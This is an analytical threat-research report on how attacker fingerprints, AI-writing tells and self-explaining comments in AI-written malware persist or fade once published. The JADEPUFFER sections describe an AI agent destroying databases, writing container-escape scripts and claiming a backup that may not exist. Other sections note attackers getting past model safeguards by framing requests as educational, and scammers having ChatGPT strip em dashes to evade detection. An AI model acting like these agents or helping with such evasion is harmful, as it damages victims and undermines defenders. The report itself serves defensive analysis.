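Miller used the survey's findings to write and publish nearly 100 YARA rules. They matched samples from more than 300 named malware families and from 39 established hacking groups. Miller calls the rules "weak signals" and meant them mainly to help analysts decide which files to examine. FireEye had found PDB paths most useful for linking pieces of malware by the same author.

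Analysts had been doing this publicly for years. Around 2013, the malware researcher behind the Hexacorn blog searched a malware collection for the most common user name in PDB paths. It was "Administrator", which does little to identify an author. Stevens (2017) described successfully tracking malware authors by their paths in *PE files and debug info*. The first premise of the argument from older signals, that adversaries can learn of the signal, clearly held here.

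Miller's account suggests several reasons why malware authors kept leaving the paths anyway. They have to debug their code like other programmers, and Microsoft's tools create the path by default. Descriptive folder names help them find their own work. The path is easy to forget because it doesn't affect the malware when they test it. Miller attributes the rest to human error.

Some malware authors did remove or replace the debug path. Miller found a significant number of samples with a blank path, and others with random letters or unrelated words in its place. Some of these may not have been deliberate, since damaged files can look similar.

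The leaks have nevertheless continued. MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection, lists 54 matches for a rule that looks for suspicious words in PDB paths, dating from July 2020 to 13 January 2026. The matches are few and depend on which files people happened to submit, so they can't show whether the habit is becoming rarer. Google Cloud Security has also recommended searching for the word "stealer", a term for malware that takes passwords and other data, in the paths of malware that first appeared within the past 30 days.

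### A false clue in Olympic Destroyer

Malware authors can also plant clues deliberately. Miller pointed out that they can write a false PDB path into a program, either to make it look like a company's product or to blame another group. The best-documented forgery of this kind involved a different clue, the Rich header.

In February 2018, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It included a wiper, a program that destroys files. Analysts at the security company Kaspersky reported on its research site, Securelist, that the wiper's Rich header exactly matched one in earlier malware from Lazarus, a hacking group widely linked to North Korea.

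Microsoft's tools write a Rich header into most programs they build. This coded list records the tools that produced the program, their versions and how many components each contributed. An exact match suggested that the same people had built both programs on the same system. The wiper's method of deleting files also resembled Lazarus's, though Kaspersky considered that similarity weak.

Kaspersky then checked the header against the rest of the program. According to the header, the attackers had used Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's development software. But the program contained startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces, and it referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. When the analysts built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, its Rich header was completely different. They concluded that the attackers had copied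 the header from a Lazarus sample.

A second copy of the wiper supported this. Its Rich header appeared genuine, and its timestamp was 10:42 on the day of the attack, less than two hours after the attackers struck hotels in Pyeongchang. The attackers had also removed a 60-minute delay before shutdown. Kaspersky thinks they built this copy in a hurry and forgot to forge the header. Timestamps are easy to forge too, but somebody uploaded the file to a scanning service that same afternoon, so it can't have been built much later than its timestamp.

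In 2018, Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still left open who was responsible for the attack. In October 2020 the British government attributed it to Russia, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in a reference work on cyber law.

Similarities can also mislead without forgery. Talos, the research team of the network company Cisco, noted that different groups may take code from the same source. Kaspersky had also found this in Olympic Destroyer, where two components resembled other malware only because they used the same freely available tool.

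The forgery failed because the program contained a second record of how it was built, which the forgers hadn't changed. The stealth modes of AI web agents fail in a similar way. A false comment is harder to catch, because the code may run the same whatever the comment says. If attackers start faking the signs of model-written code, as Morin expects they might, analysts will need other evidence of who or what wrote it.

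### Who changed, and who didn't

In these cases, whether attackers removed a signal depended more on what they gained than on how much effort it took. Most criminals replaced macros within months, even though they had to find new file types and new ways to get people to open them, because a macro that Office refuses to run is useless to them. Leaving out a PDB path only takes a change to a build setting, but many malware authors never made it, because malware works just as well with an embarrassing folder name in it.

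Attackers also adapt faster when they can see what is stopping them. A bot can detect within seconds whether a website has blocked it and try again with another fingerprint. Wu and colleagues found that scrapers kept randomizing their browser fingerprints to avoid blocks, whereas fraudsters imitated real customers to get more transactions through. A malware author gets much less information. If antivirus software catches a program, the author may not know which feature triggered the detection, and an analyst who uses a PDB path to link two attacks may not publish the result until much later, if at all.

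Once one attacker finds a way around a defense, others can copy it. After the macro block, Proofpoint saw new techniques spread from one group to several others within weeks or months. But some large groups adapted slowly. Proofpoint (2023) described Emotet's operators, who sent more than 25 million messages in 2022, as lethargic in adjusting to the loss of macros.

Hacking groups varied just as widely in how careless they were. Miller found hundreds of leaked paths from APT36, very few from APT30 and apparently none from APT38. APT29, one of the more careful groups, had leaked only a few in thousands of pieces of malware. A signal that depends on carelessness can last for many years and still miss the attackers defenders most want to find.

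Payload narration is probably more like the PDB path than the TLS fingerprint or the macro. An operator who loses access to a victim's server will rarely learn that a comment was the reason. That makes a slow decline more likely, with careless operators leaving comments long after careful ones have stopped. But a new model release could still remove the comments from many attackers' scripts at once, just as a Chrome update changed the JA3 fingerprints of millions of users without their knowledge.

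## Telltale phrases in AI-written text after they became known

Several verbal habits of language models became widely known between 2023 and 2025, and researchers have since measured how some of them changed. In one large collection of research articles, the excess use of "delve" fell by half in about eight months. The em dash, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing, kept spreading. OpenAI also found scammers removing em dashes from their text, which is direct evidence that criminals sometimes react to a known sign.

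### A botnet that posted its own refusals

In early 2023, ChatGPT usually answered a forbidden request with a standard refusal containing phrases such as "as an AI language model". Some automated accounts on Twitter (now X) posted whatever the model produced, including these refusals.

For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter posts from October 2022 to April 2023 for that phrase. They found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts and checked 100 of the accounts by hand. Of these, about three-quarters probably belonged to people quoting or sharing ChatGPT's output, and the rest looked like bots. The phrase almost certainly came from a model, but it was weak evidence that the account was a bot.

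Some of the bots kept linking to the same three websites, which were made to look like news outlets. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of these sites and named the group the fox8 botnet, after one of them. These accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They used stolen selfies, and they followed and replied to one another to look popular.

All 1,140 accounts had posted the telltale phrase, since Yang and Menczer count 7,972 other accounts that posted it, and the two groups add up to the original 9,112. The search would therefore have missed any account in the same network that never posted a refusal, and any botnet whose operator filtered refusals out.

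Even these careless operators seldom revealed that they were using AI. Yang and Menczer found 1,205 self-revealing tweets in the accounts' recent posts. The accounts had posted about 150 tweets each on average, so these tweets made up roughly 1% of their output. Of these, about 81% were refusals to write something harmful, and 12% came from requests the model couldn't carry out, such as browsing Twitter.

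The bots were very hard to find without the phrase. Botometer, which scores Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features, missed nearly all of them. Yang and Menczer also tried OpenAI's detector for AI-written text on 1,986 random accounts, and it labelled 815 of them as bots. They checked the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that seemed suspicious.

Yang and Menczer predicted that operators would filter out such phrases or switch to models without safeguards. Counts that would test this prediction are hard to find. The closest later evidence comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams that told three commercial models to pose as a human. The researchers asked each model five questions such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each, and no model admitted to being an AI. A scammer using those instructions wouldn't need to filter out such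 admissions. But most of fox8's telltale posts were refusals of harmful requests, which the experiment didn't test.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

Research articles provide a much better record, because publishers and preprint servers keep dated copies of them all. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of 1,294,653 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2018 and 2024. In March and April 2024, several research teams published lists of words that ChatGPT overused. "Delve", "intricate" and some other well-known words on these lists had become much more common since ChatGPT's release, but their use began to fall that April. Geng and Trotta graph the fall but don't give a percentage.

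The use of less noticed words such as "significant" and "additionally" kept rising through 2024. Geng and Trotta had pointed out these words in April 2024, but their paper had only 11 citations when they checked. Two papers that named rarer words had 87 and 58. Geng and Trotta also think common words arouse less suspicion.

Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, provide figures that allow an estimate of the half-life. They searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms and recorded the share of articles that contained each one. Some of the terms fell quickly in 2025, and others didn't fall at all:

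| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Approximate half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% | 8 months |
| meticulously | 0.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 16 months |
| showcasing | 0.2% | 5.4% | 3.8% | 23 months |
| intricate | 1.6% | 13.5% | 10.7% | 31 months |
| pivotal | 4.5% | 17.9% | 18.0% | no decline |
| underscores | 0.7% | 15.6% | 22.8% | no decline |

Some authors used these words before ChatGPT, so the half-lives in the last column apply only to the excess over 2022. For "delve" the calculation is:

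excess in 2024 = 4.9 − 0.5 = 4.4 percentage points

excess in 2025 = 2.1 − 0.5 = 1.6 percentage points

halvings = log₂(4.4 / 1.6) ≈ 1.46

half-life = 12 months / 1.46 ≈ 8 months

This estimate is rough because it compares averages for whole years, and articles come out months after their authors write them. It also measures the share of all articles that use the word, when the share of AI-assisted articles would be a better measure. If more authors used AI in 2025 than in 2024, as the rise of "underscores" suggests, "delve" disappeared from AI-assisted articles faster than the estimate implies.

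*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 14,262 papers from CHI, a large conference on how people use computers. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. The fall after 2024 implies a half-life of about 7 months and returned the word to about its pre-ChatGPT level. "Underscore" kept rising between 2024 and 2026, from 0.83 to 1.23 times per 10,000 words.

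The vocabulary as a whole has lasted much longer than its most famous word. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) tracked 31 marker words in engineering journal abstracts. Their combined rate peaked at 58.4 per 10,000 words in June 2025 and had fallen only to 51.5 by December. If the trend from before ChatGPT had continued, the rate would have been about 27.

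The mix of words was also changing. Between the first and second halves of 2025, "robust" rose by 32% and "paradigm" by 78%, while "additionally", which had still been rising on arXiv in 2024, fell by 28%. A researcher who keeps updating the list can still measure AI use across thousands of articles, much as Hotmail kept its filter working by retraining it on recent spam. But the list is little help in judging a single text, because nearly half of the engineering abstracts published after ChatGPT's release had none of the 31 words.

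Writers may find it harder to correct for words that models underuse. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) points out that an author can easily replace a suspicious word but can't so easily add missing ones naturally. Geng and Trotta found that "is" and "are" were becoming steadily rarer in abstracts, which they attribute to AI.

### Scammers and the em dash

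OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes scammers, probably based in Cambodia, who told ChatGPT to remove em dashes from its output, though the summary at the front leaves open the possibility that they deleted the dashes by hand. People had been discussing em dashes online for months as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI concludes that the scammers knew this.

The case doesn't show how common such requests are or whether removing the dashes fooled more victims. The scammers' targets lost a possible warning sign, but OpenAI could still read the instruction to remove the dashes.

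Other malicious users in the same report were less careful. One Chinese-language phishing group asked ChatGPT for many small changes to the tone and wording of its emails but left implausible sample contact details in the signatures. A Russian influence operation used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta exposed it. The publicity may have prompted that drop, but OpenAI had also disrupted the operation, which may have contributed.

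Scammers also have a reason to accept some AI habits. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes several scam operations that used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and less obviously written by non-native speakers. Clumsy English is an older warning sign of a scam, and a scammer who removes it with ChatGPT may add em dashes in the process, but can then remove those too.

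Most other writers seem not to have tried to avoid em dashes. According to *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026), the rate of em dashes in press releases from members of the US Congress more than doubled in 2025, after being stable for several years. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that em dash use was growing faster than before in all four of its collections of preprint abstracts. In the CHI papers, dashes of this kind rose from 1.21 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.08 in 2026, the highest rate in the conference's history, though Kosch and colleagues warn against relying on a single year.

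### Who removed the words?

A mark can become rarer because writers edit it out, because they tell the model to avoid it, or because developers change the model. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, describe the writer's side with a mathematical model. Each writer decides how much of the work to give to an AI and how much to edit the result, and tries to maximize:

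quality − penalty if detected − cost of writing by hand − cost of editing

The model assumes that editing out the mark takes more effort than any improvement in quality would justify. Writers therefore leave it in until readers start to penalize it, and then some remove it. As a result, the mark spreads when AI becomes available and declines when people learn what to look for. Jagadeesan and colleagues report the same pattern in word frequencies on arXiv.

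Telltale phrases can become less common even if people aren't using less AI. In some versions of the model, detection leads writers to use more AI, because they are already editing out the habits that made its text worse. But the model assumes that the AI's own habits stay the same. If a developer trained "delve" out of a new release, that could produce the same rise and fall without any writer changing their behavior.

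The timing of the decline on arXiv suggests that authors at least started it. Geng and Trotta argue that a new model would have taken longer to affect the abstracts, whereas authors could change their wording as soon as they saw the lists. GPT-4o, which other researchers had credited with the decline, may have accelerated it but can't have started it, because OpenAI released the model in May 2024, a month after the decline began.

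Kosch and colleagues think developers caused the drop in the CHI papers. Only some of the known words became less common, and they suggest that newer models had stopped producing those. This isn't conclusive, because authors who had heard only about "delve" would leave the same uneven pattern. The em dashes that remained are better evidence for their view, since authors who were carefully removing every well-known sign of AI would probably have removed those too.

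Developers can change such habits. For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write essays and counted the em dashes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per 1,000 words, while two of Meta's Llama models used none. One Llama model used 0.49 before Meta trained it to follow instructions, so that training probably removed the em dashes. Freeburg also cites a public statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes to suit its users.

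Telling the model to avoid a telltale sign works less reliably. Some of the models in Freeburg's tests kept using em dashes after being explicitly told not to. Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", and it used them less often but didn't stop completely.

Readers can't tell from a published article whether its author deleted a word or told the model to leave it out, because the final text is the same. The company that runs the model can see the instruction, as OpenAI did with the scammers. Researchers could identify a change made by the developer by giving old and new models the same prompts and counting the telltale words in the unedited output. Neither Geng and Trotta's data nor Kosch and colleagues' include such a comparison, and Cokyasar says the engineering data can't separate the effects of new tools from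 those of authors' new habits.

### Why attackers may react differently

Researchers have unusually strong reasons to remove signs of AI from their abstracts. They put their names on the text, usually reread it before publication, and may lose respect if colleagues think a machine wrote it. Replacing "delve" takes a few seconds. Scammers are in a similar position, since their victims read every message and may become suspicious.

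The penalty in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model is close to zero for the operator of an attacking agent until defenders use comments to block attacks and attackers find out. Attackers will therefore probably be slower to remove comments themselves than authors are to remove telltale phrases.

A new model release could still remove the comments, but model developers may have little reason to do so. OpenAI adjusted its models' use of em dashes to suit its users, whereas many programmers want comments in their code. Payload narration may therefore have a longer half-life than the eight months for "delve", unless developers start training models to write fewer comments for another reason, such as cost.

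## The JADEPUFFER attacks before and after the report on their self-explaining code

In early July 2026 Sysdig publicized the comments in one AI attacker's code, and the same attacker came back within about two weeks. This allows a rare comparison of the explanations in attack code before and after attackers could read about them. The scripts in the second report contain no stated reasons for choosing targets, but there are too few scripts to show that the attacker's habits had changed. The attacker also kept using an email address and a network address that the first report had published, so the operator probably hadn't read it or didn't care.

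### The first attack

JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator. The first attack took place in late June 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. It began on a server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on top of language models. Older versions have a known flaw that lets outsiders run their own code on the server. Clark says such servers are attractive targets because they often hold keys to AI services and cloud accounts, and people tend to set them up quickly and without protection.

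The agent searched the server for passwords and keys, then looked for other machines it could reach. Its real target was a separate server with a MySQL database and Nacos, an Alibaba service that stores other programs' settings. The agent encrypted all 1,342 configuration records in Nacos, deleted the originals and left a ransom note in a new database table. Then it started deleting whole databases, using code that contained the comment about "High-ROI databases".

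Clark concludes that the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying, because the agent generated a random key, printed it once and never saved or sent it. That may be slightly too strong, since an agent normally reads what its payloads print, and the key could still be in the operator's session logs.

The more than 600 payloads arrived in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A defender who searched the raw traffic for English phrases would have found nothing. Base64 is easy to decode, but detection software has to decode it before looking for comments.

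Clark writes that the decoded payloads were "saturated with natural-language commentary" explaining the reason for each action. The report includes only about ten excerpts, and roughly half of them have comments. Most of the comments describe the next few lines of code, for example "Create new admin user". Only the excerpt about deleting databases gives a reason for choosing a target. The attacker may not have written the comment beside the line that prints the encryption key, that the key was "never stored or sent", because it sounds more like Clark explaining the code to readers.

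### Why Sysdig thinks an AI ran the attack

Clark gives four lines of evidence for the agent's autonomy. The first is the comments, but Clark calls the speed of the agent's repairs the most precise. The agent created an administrator account in Nacos, tried to log in and failed. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible causes at once. Thirty-one seconds after the failed login, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the account and recreated it a different way, and 11 seconds after that it logged in. Later, when the database silently failed to delete some data because other data depended on it, the agent's next payload dealt with that problem. An ordinary script can retry a failed step, but it usually can't work out why the step failed.

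Sysdig had also planted text where the attacker would find it, and the agent acted on it. In an August interview on *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast*, Clark explained how such traps work. The text is an ordinary paragraph, sometimes in a rare language, that includes a description of the location of a file or web address. A simple script can't find the location because it has no pattern to search for, so whoever goes there must have understood the paragraph. A person could do that too, but couldn't also have sent hundreds of payloads in such a short time.

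The last piece of evidence, the Bitcoin address in the ransom note, is much weaker. The address is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have remembered it from training. But it also belongs to a real wallet, which has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions, and the operator may have supplied it. Clark leaves open which explanation is right.

The conclusion that an AI ran the attack doesn't depend on the comments. When the podcast's host asked how Sysdig knew, Clark named the volume of activity and the planted text, Morin added the 31-second repair, and neither mentioned the comments.

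In July, however, Clark had given them much more weight, urging defenders under the heading "Intent is now legible" to use the narration for detection and for triage (deciding which alerts to look at first). Triage seems the more realistic use, because once somebody has captured and decoded a payload, they can judge in seconds how urgent the case is from a comment about which databases to destroy.

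Clark didn't publish a detection rule that searches for such comments, or a count of how often they appear in harmless scripts. Without that count, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio. The report's specific recommendations were to fix the known flaws, restrict access to databases, and watch for suspicious processes, scheduled tasks and known attacker addresses, none of which requires reading the comments.

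### The person behind the agent

Sysdig described the attack as driven entirely by a language model, and some news coverage left out the human operator. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes an objection from Aaron Walton, a threat analyst at the security company Expel. Walton points out that a person directed the model, and that this person looks like an amateur who let an agent encrypt a system without making sure anyone kept the key. Walton also says the operator didn't provide a Bitcoin address of their own, which is a stronger claim than Clark's evidence supports.

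Clark agreed that a person was heavily involved, and told CyberScoop that a human had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the operation. The agent also logged in to the database with an administrator password that it hadn't found in the victim's systems, so someone had probably obtained it in an earlier break-in.

This limits what we can learn about targeting from the comments. A person had already picked the victim, and the payloads don't include the reasons. The comment about return on investment is only about the agent's later choice among the databases on that server.

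Walton's point also matters for how quickly narration might fade, because an operator who didn't notice that the encryption key was missing probably wasn't reading the comments either.

### Comments that may be false

The note about a backup, for which Clark found no evidence, gave a server address that appears nowhere else in the captured payloads.

The note could have come about in several ways. The agent may have planned a backup and never made one, the operator may have told it that one existed, or the model may have invented the backup. The note could even be true, since Sysdig saw only part of the operation. Somebody had the database password before the attack began and could have copied the data by a route that Sysdig wasn't watching. The agent's instructions might settle the question, but Clark never saw them.

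If the attackers have a copy of the deleted data, they can threaten to publish it, and the victim may have to tell customers about a data breach. If there is no copy, the data may be gone for good.

Clark was careful to call the backup the agent's own assertion, but some descriptions of the attack still implied it was real. The report's list of attacker addresses labels that server "Exfil / staging server" (exfiltration is the theft of data). In the CyberScoop interview, Clark mentioned "the staging server used for the stolen data", as if the theft had been established. Two weeks later, Clark's second report again found no evidence of data theft in the first attack.

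Other text from the same attack was also misleading. A comment described the encrypted copy of the configuration records as a "backup", although the agent was about to delete the originals. The ransom note specified encryption with a 256-bit key, but MySQL uses a 128-bit key by default. The note also listed customer data as encrypted, but the configuration records are the only data Clark describes as encrypted.

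A comment can therefore be good evidence that a model wrote the code, even if it is poor evidence of what the code did. An analyst still has to check the network records to find out whether data left the network.

### The return

Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER evolves* on 20 July that the operator had returned to the same Langflow server through the same flaw. This time the agent tried to download ENCFORGE, ransomware that looks for about 180 types of file. Many are formats for AI models and training data, which can be very expensive to recreate. According to Clark, retraining one commercial model can cost $75,000 to $500,000.

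The download failed. Langflow was running in a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The agent began writing scripts to break out of the container and run the ransomware on the machine itself. Each version corrected a fault in the one before. Clark counts six scripts in 5 minutes 24 seconds, though the accompanying timeline lists seven versions over 5 minutes 27 seconds. In the August interview, Clark said the attacker had "tried to run" the ransomware and that there were no AI models on the system.

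The two reports compare as follows:

| | Report of 1 July | Report of 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons for targets | A comment ranks databases by return, and a printed message picks out another for its size | None in the printed scripts |
| Step labels | Comments on many steps, some of them numbered | "Step 1" to "Step 4" in the final script |
| Help text | None shown | Built into ENCFORGE, describing its encryption and options |
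| Repair after failure | A failed login fixed in 31 seconds | A way around a failed download, built in under six minutes |
| Form of the tools | Throwaway Python scripts | Python scripts and a compiled, packed program |
| Main evidence for an AI operator | Comments, fast repair and a response to planted text | Fast repair |
| Detection advice | Use the narration, and watch for suspicious actions and known addresses | Watch for suspicious actions and fixed strings |

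Any narration in ENCFORGE's source code could be missing or hidden in the finished program, even if its author did nothing to remove it. Compiling turns source code into processor instructions and discards the comments. Packing then compresses the result, so most of the remaining text can't be searched until someone unpacks it. Clark said in the interview that it is very hard to tell whether AI wrote a Go program like ENCFORGE, but thought AI had probably written this one.

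Some readable text remains in ENCFORGE, whose help text gives examples of AI file types that an attacker might want to add to the list. Clark compares this to the way many AI-driven attackers document their tools, but human programmers write help text for command-line programs too. The text may also help an agent learn to run the program, which would give the operator a reason to keep it.

Clark's YARA rule for ENCFORGE searches for other leftovers, including log messages, a sentence from the ransom note and folder names from the programmer's source code. Every match requires at least one of the folder names, so the rule relies on much the same carelessness that left debug paths in older malware. It works only on the unpacked program.

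### Did the operator react to the first report?

The operator could have learned about the comments from the news. The Next Web (2026) reported on 3 July that plain-English notes in the code had revealed that a machine was behind the attack. Anyone who searched for news about the attack would have found this easily.

But other evidence suggests that the operator hadn't read the first report. It listed the attacker's network address and the email address in the ransom note, and JADEPUFFER used both again in the second attack. Sysdig connected the two attacks mainly through these addresses. The operator also returned to a server that Sysdig had evidently been watching. Someone who had read the report closely enough to worry about comments would presumably have changed the addresses first.

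The operator had little time to react to the first report, though the dates aren't entirely clear. The first report is dated 1 July, and Clark repeats that date in the second. But Clark also writes that JADEPUFFER returned "following the publication of our initial research on July 3, 2026", where 3 July could be the date of the publication or of the return. If the attacker returned on 3 July, the operator had only two days to read the report and change tools. The attacker probably returned by 15 July, the date on Clark's detection rule for ENCFORGE.

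An operator with a coding agent might build new ransomware in two days or less. But Clark doesn't say when ENCFORGE was built, and work on it may have started before the first report came out. Clark's own explanation is that the operator was investing in reusable tools. It's also possible that someone else wrote ENCFORGE and sold or gave it to the operator.

The missing reasons for targets are weak evidence of change as well. Suppose that 10% of the payloads in the first attack gave a reason for choosing a target, as one of about ten excerpts did. The true share was probably lower, since Clark would naturally have printed the most striking ones. If the habit continued unchanged, a single script from the second attack would still have a 90% chance of containing no such reason. If the habit had stopped, the chance would be 100%. The likelihood ratio is:

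1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1

The second report prints only one of the scripts in full, so the absence of a reason hardly changes the odds that narration had stopped. To detect a change with reasonable confidence, Sysdig would have to examine a random sample large enough that an unchanged habit would almost certainly show up:

0.9ⁿ < 0.05, so n ≥ 29

Twenty-nine payloads without a stated reason would be fairly good evidence that the share with one had fallen from 10%. Sysdig could check this if it captured enough payloads in the second attack, but it hasn't published a count.

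The agent also had fewer choices to explain in the second attack. In June it had to decide which databases to delete. In July ENCFORGE already contained a list of file types to encrypt, so the agent only had to get the program running. Its comments described this in four labelled steps.

Clark never wrote that the narration had stopped, and the second report's table of changes doesn't mention narration. On 21 July, a day after that report, Morin wrote that "for now", code from language models "narrates itself". Morin recommended using comments to hunt for attacks but advised against treating them as fixed signatures to block. Sysdig evidently still considered narration a signal.

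Models may also refuse to help attackers hide. Clark said in the podcast interview that models are more likely to refuse a request if the user asks them to be stealthy, but gave no figures. It isn't clear whether refusals would make it much harder for attackers to remove comments.

### Two attacks from May

Narration already varied before July. Sysdig had published reports on two other AI-driven attacks in the preceding weeks, and both attacks contained far less of it. A drop after July would therefore be less meaningful than if narration had been constant until then.

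*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack on 10 May, the first intrusion by an AI agent that Sysdig had captured. The attacker broke into a server running marimo, a program for working with Python code, and copied an internal database within about an hour. Clark cites one comment, written in Chinese above a block of commands, which translates as "See what else we can do". The commands' output contained no explanations.

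Clark argues that a prepared script would have no such thoughts and that a person couldn't have worked at "sub-second cadence" from six network addresses at once. The same passage gives a rate of one block of commands every ten seconds, which a person could manage more easily. The rest of the evidence is better. The agent used passwords from earlier results in later commands. It also guessed what the database contained. It seemed to expect the tables of a particular application, but it also asked for one that isn't part of that application.

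The second attack, on 29 May, also started with marimo. The agent broke out of its container and copied the centrally stored passwords and keys of a group of connected servers. Clark (2026), in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, identified the attacker as an AI partly because it followed an instruction that Sysdig had hidden in an error message. The agent had also tested its delivery method with harmless text before it sent real scripts. Clark doesn't mention any comments explaining the agent's aims.

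Narration in Sysdig's four published attacks went from one comment to almost none, then to a great deal, then to a few step labels. The drop from June to July may just be part of this variation between attacks. Different models could explain some of the variation, and CyberScoop reported that Sysdig had found evidence of more than one model in the June attack alone. Sysdig was also the only observer of each attack, and it chose which parts to publish.

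Both May attacks did leave another kind of readable text, because the agents printed separators or short headings between results, such as "SSH" before the output of a search for login keys. Clark thinks these let the agent divide up a long block of output when it decides what to do next. JADEPUFFER's July script also printed a short label before each result.

Labels like these may last longer than comments if the agent depends on them, but they are less informative. A legitimate programmer's agent may print the same labels for the same reason, so on an ordinary server the labels, like quick repair, are better evidence of an AI than of an attack.

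Clark had already drawn a similar conclusion about detection on 26 May, in the report on the first marimo attack. Because an agent writes new commands for each target, Clark expected fixed signatures to lose their value quickly and advised defenders to look for what an attacker is trying to do, such as reading passwords or copying a database. Clark gave this advice five weeks before calling intent "legible", so the 20 July report's emphasis on actions isn't a sign that comments had stopped working as a detection signal.

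## Malware written with AI: 22,000 marked files and one framework without marks

The four AI-driven attacks that Sysdig reported were too few to show a trend. The security company Arctic Wolf collected 22,331 files from malware repositories, covering February 2025 to February 2026, all with signs of AI use. The number of new files per month stayed roughly level for most of that period. But Arctic Wolf found the files by searching for those signs, so its count can't show how many malware authors have stopped leaving them. Analysts can also miss signs that are present. When Check Point first described VoidLink, an advanced malware framework that one developer built with AI in about a week, it credited expert developers and didn't mention AI.

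### What Arctic Wolf's rules searched for

Arctic Wolf wrote YARA rules for habits that are common in model-written code. These include tutorial-style comments, numbered steps, emoji, section headers like those in a chatbot's answers, and leftover references from web searches. Other rules looked for malware that calls a language model while it runs. These rules had the most matches:

| What the rule looked for | Share of matches |
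|---|---|
| Emoji in batch files (Windows command scripts) and similar scripts | 30% |
| Model-written Python packed into a standalone program | 18% |
| Emoji in any kind of executable code | 9% |
| Calls to a language model while the program runs | 8% |
| Passwords or keys for AI services | 7% |
| Leftover model phrases and disclaimers | 5% |
| Batch files with more comments than code | 5% |

The two emoji rules account for 39% of the matches, and the rule for heavy commenting accounts for only 5%. The commenting rule covers only one kind of script and requires a file to have more comments than code. The share of files with ordinary explanatory comments could be far higher, but Arctic Wolf doesn't report it.

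Some marks identify the model. When DeepSeek searches the web, it inserts numbered citation markers into its answer, and Arctic Wolf found these markers in the middle of malware code. A person is unlikely to type them by hand, so the author had probably pasted in the model's answer without cleaning it up. Other authors kept file names that began with "deepseek_". Arctic Wolf reports such names on more than half of the 92 files it reviewed manually, but it chose those files partly for their distinctive markers, so the share in the whole collection may be much lower.

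Signature-based antivirus software, which looks for known patterns, detected nothing in 39% of the files when Arctic Wolf collected them. Arctic Wolf takes this as a sign that the malware was new or built to evade detection. But some of the files may have been harmless, because people also upload ordinary programs to scanning services. Arctic Wolf doesn't report how often its rules match harmless code. It also sells protection that doesn't depend on signatures, so it benefits if signatures look weak.

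Some of the files were too broken to do harm. Several Python scripts tried to load Mimikatz, a Windows program for stealing passwords, as if it were a Python library, and crashed immediately. Arctic Wolf thinks they came from beginners who hadn't yet got a model to produce working code.

Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of the files, or about 310, to known hacking groups, and says the rest came overwhelmingly from "unknown or lower-skill actors". But an unknown author may still be skilled. Known groups could be rare in the collection because they use less AI or because they clean up their code. Some of their files could also have gone unrecognized, since code from the same model tends to look alike no matter who asked for it.

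Skilled developers don't always remove the signs that AI helped write their malware. NyxStealer, a password stealer that its developers sell to other criminals, was one of the most mature programs that Arctic Wolf examined. They had refined it over six generations, and the code still showed these signs.

### Disclaimers that the attackers left in

*AI/LLM-Generated Malware Used to Exploit React2Shell* (Bill and Jones, 2026) is based on a single script that an attacker ran on a honeypot belonging to the security company Darktrace. The script exploited React2Shell, a flaw in popular software for building websites, to install a program that mines cryptocurrency. The script's opening comment described it as a network scanner and included the words "Educational/Research Purpose Only".

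Bill and Jones think a model wrote the script, mainly because it had thorough comments throughout, the same reason Clark gave in the JADEPUFFER case. They think the disclaimer suggests that the attacker got past the model's safeguards by calling the request educational. The disclaimer alone is weak evidence of AI, because human authors of public hacking tools have long used the same phrase.

At least one comment may have been useful to the attacker. It marked the function that carried out the exploit and warned against modifying it. If the attacker later asked a model to revise the script, the warning might have stopped it from breaking that function. An attacker who deleted every comment would lose that protection.

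The script spread despite its comments. According to public statistics from the mining service, the attacker had infected 91 machines but earned only about £5.

Unit 42 found a similar disclaimer in TuxBot v3 Evolution, a framework for taking over internet-connected devices and using them to flood websites with traffic. About 60 source files had the same header, which described the code as intended for "educational and authorized security research only". The developer had also left the model's reasoning in the comments. One comment, about files the model had made earlier, read "I created them so I should know?" Others referred to "the user", meaning the developer.

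Normally, only the model's provider or user can see such text. Some comments were also wrong. In one file, they described a well-known method of protecting passwords, but the code used a different one.

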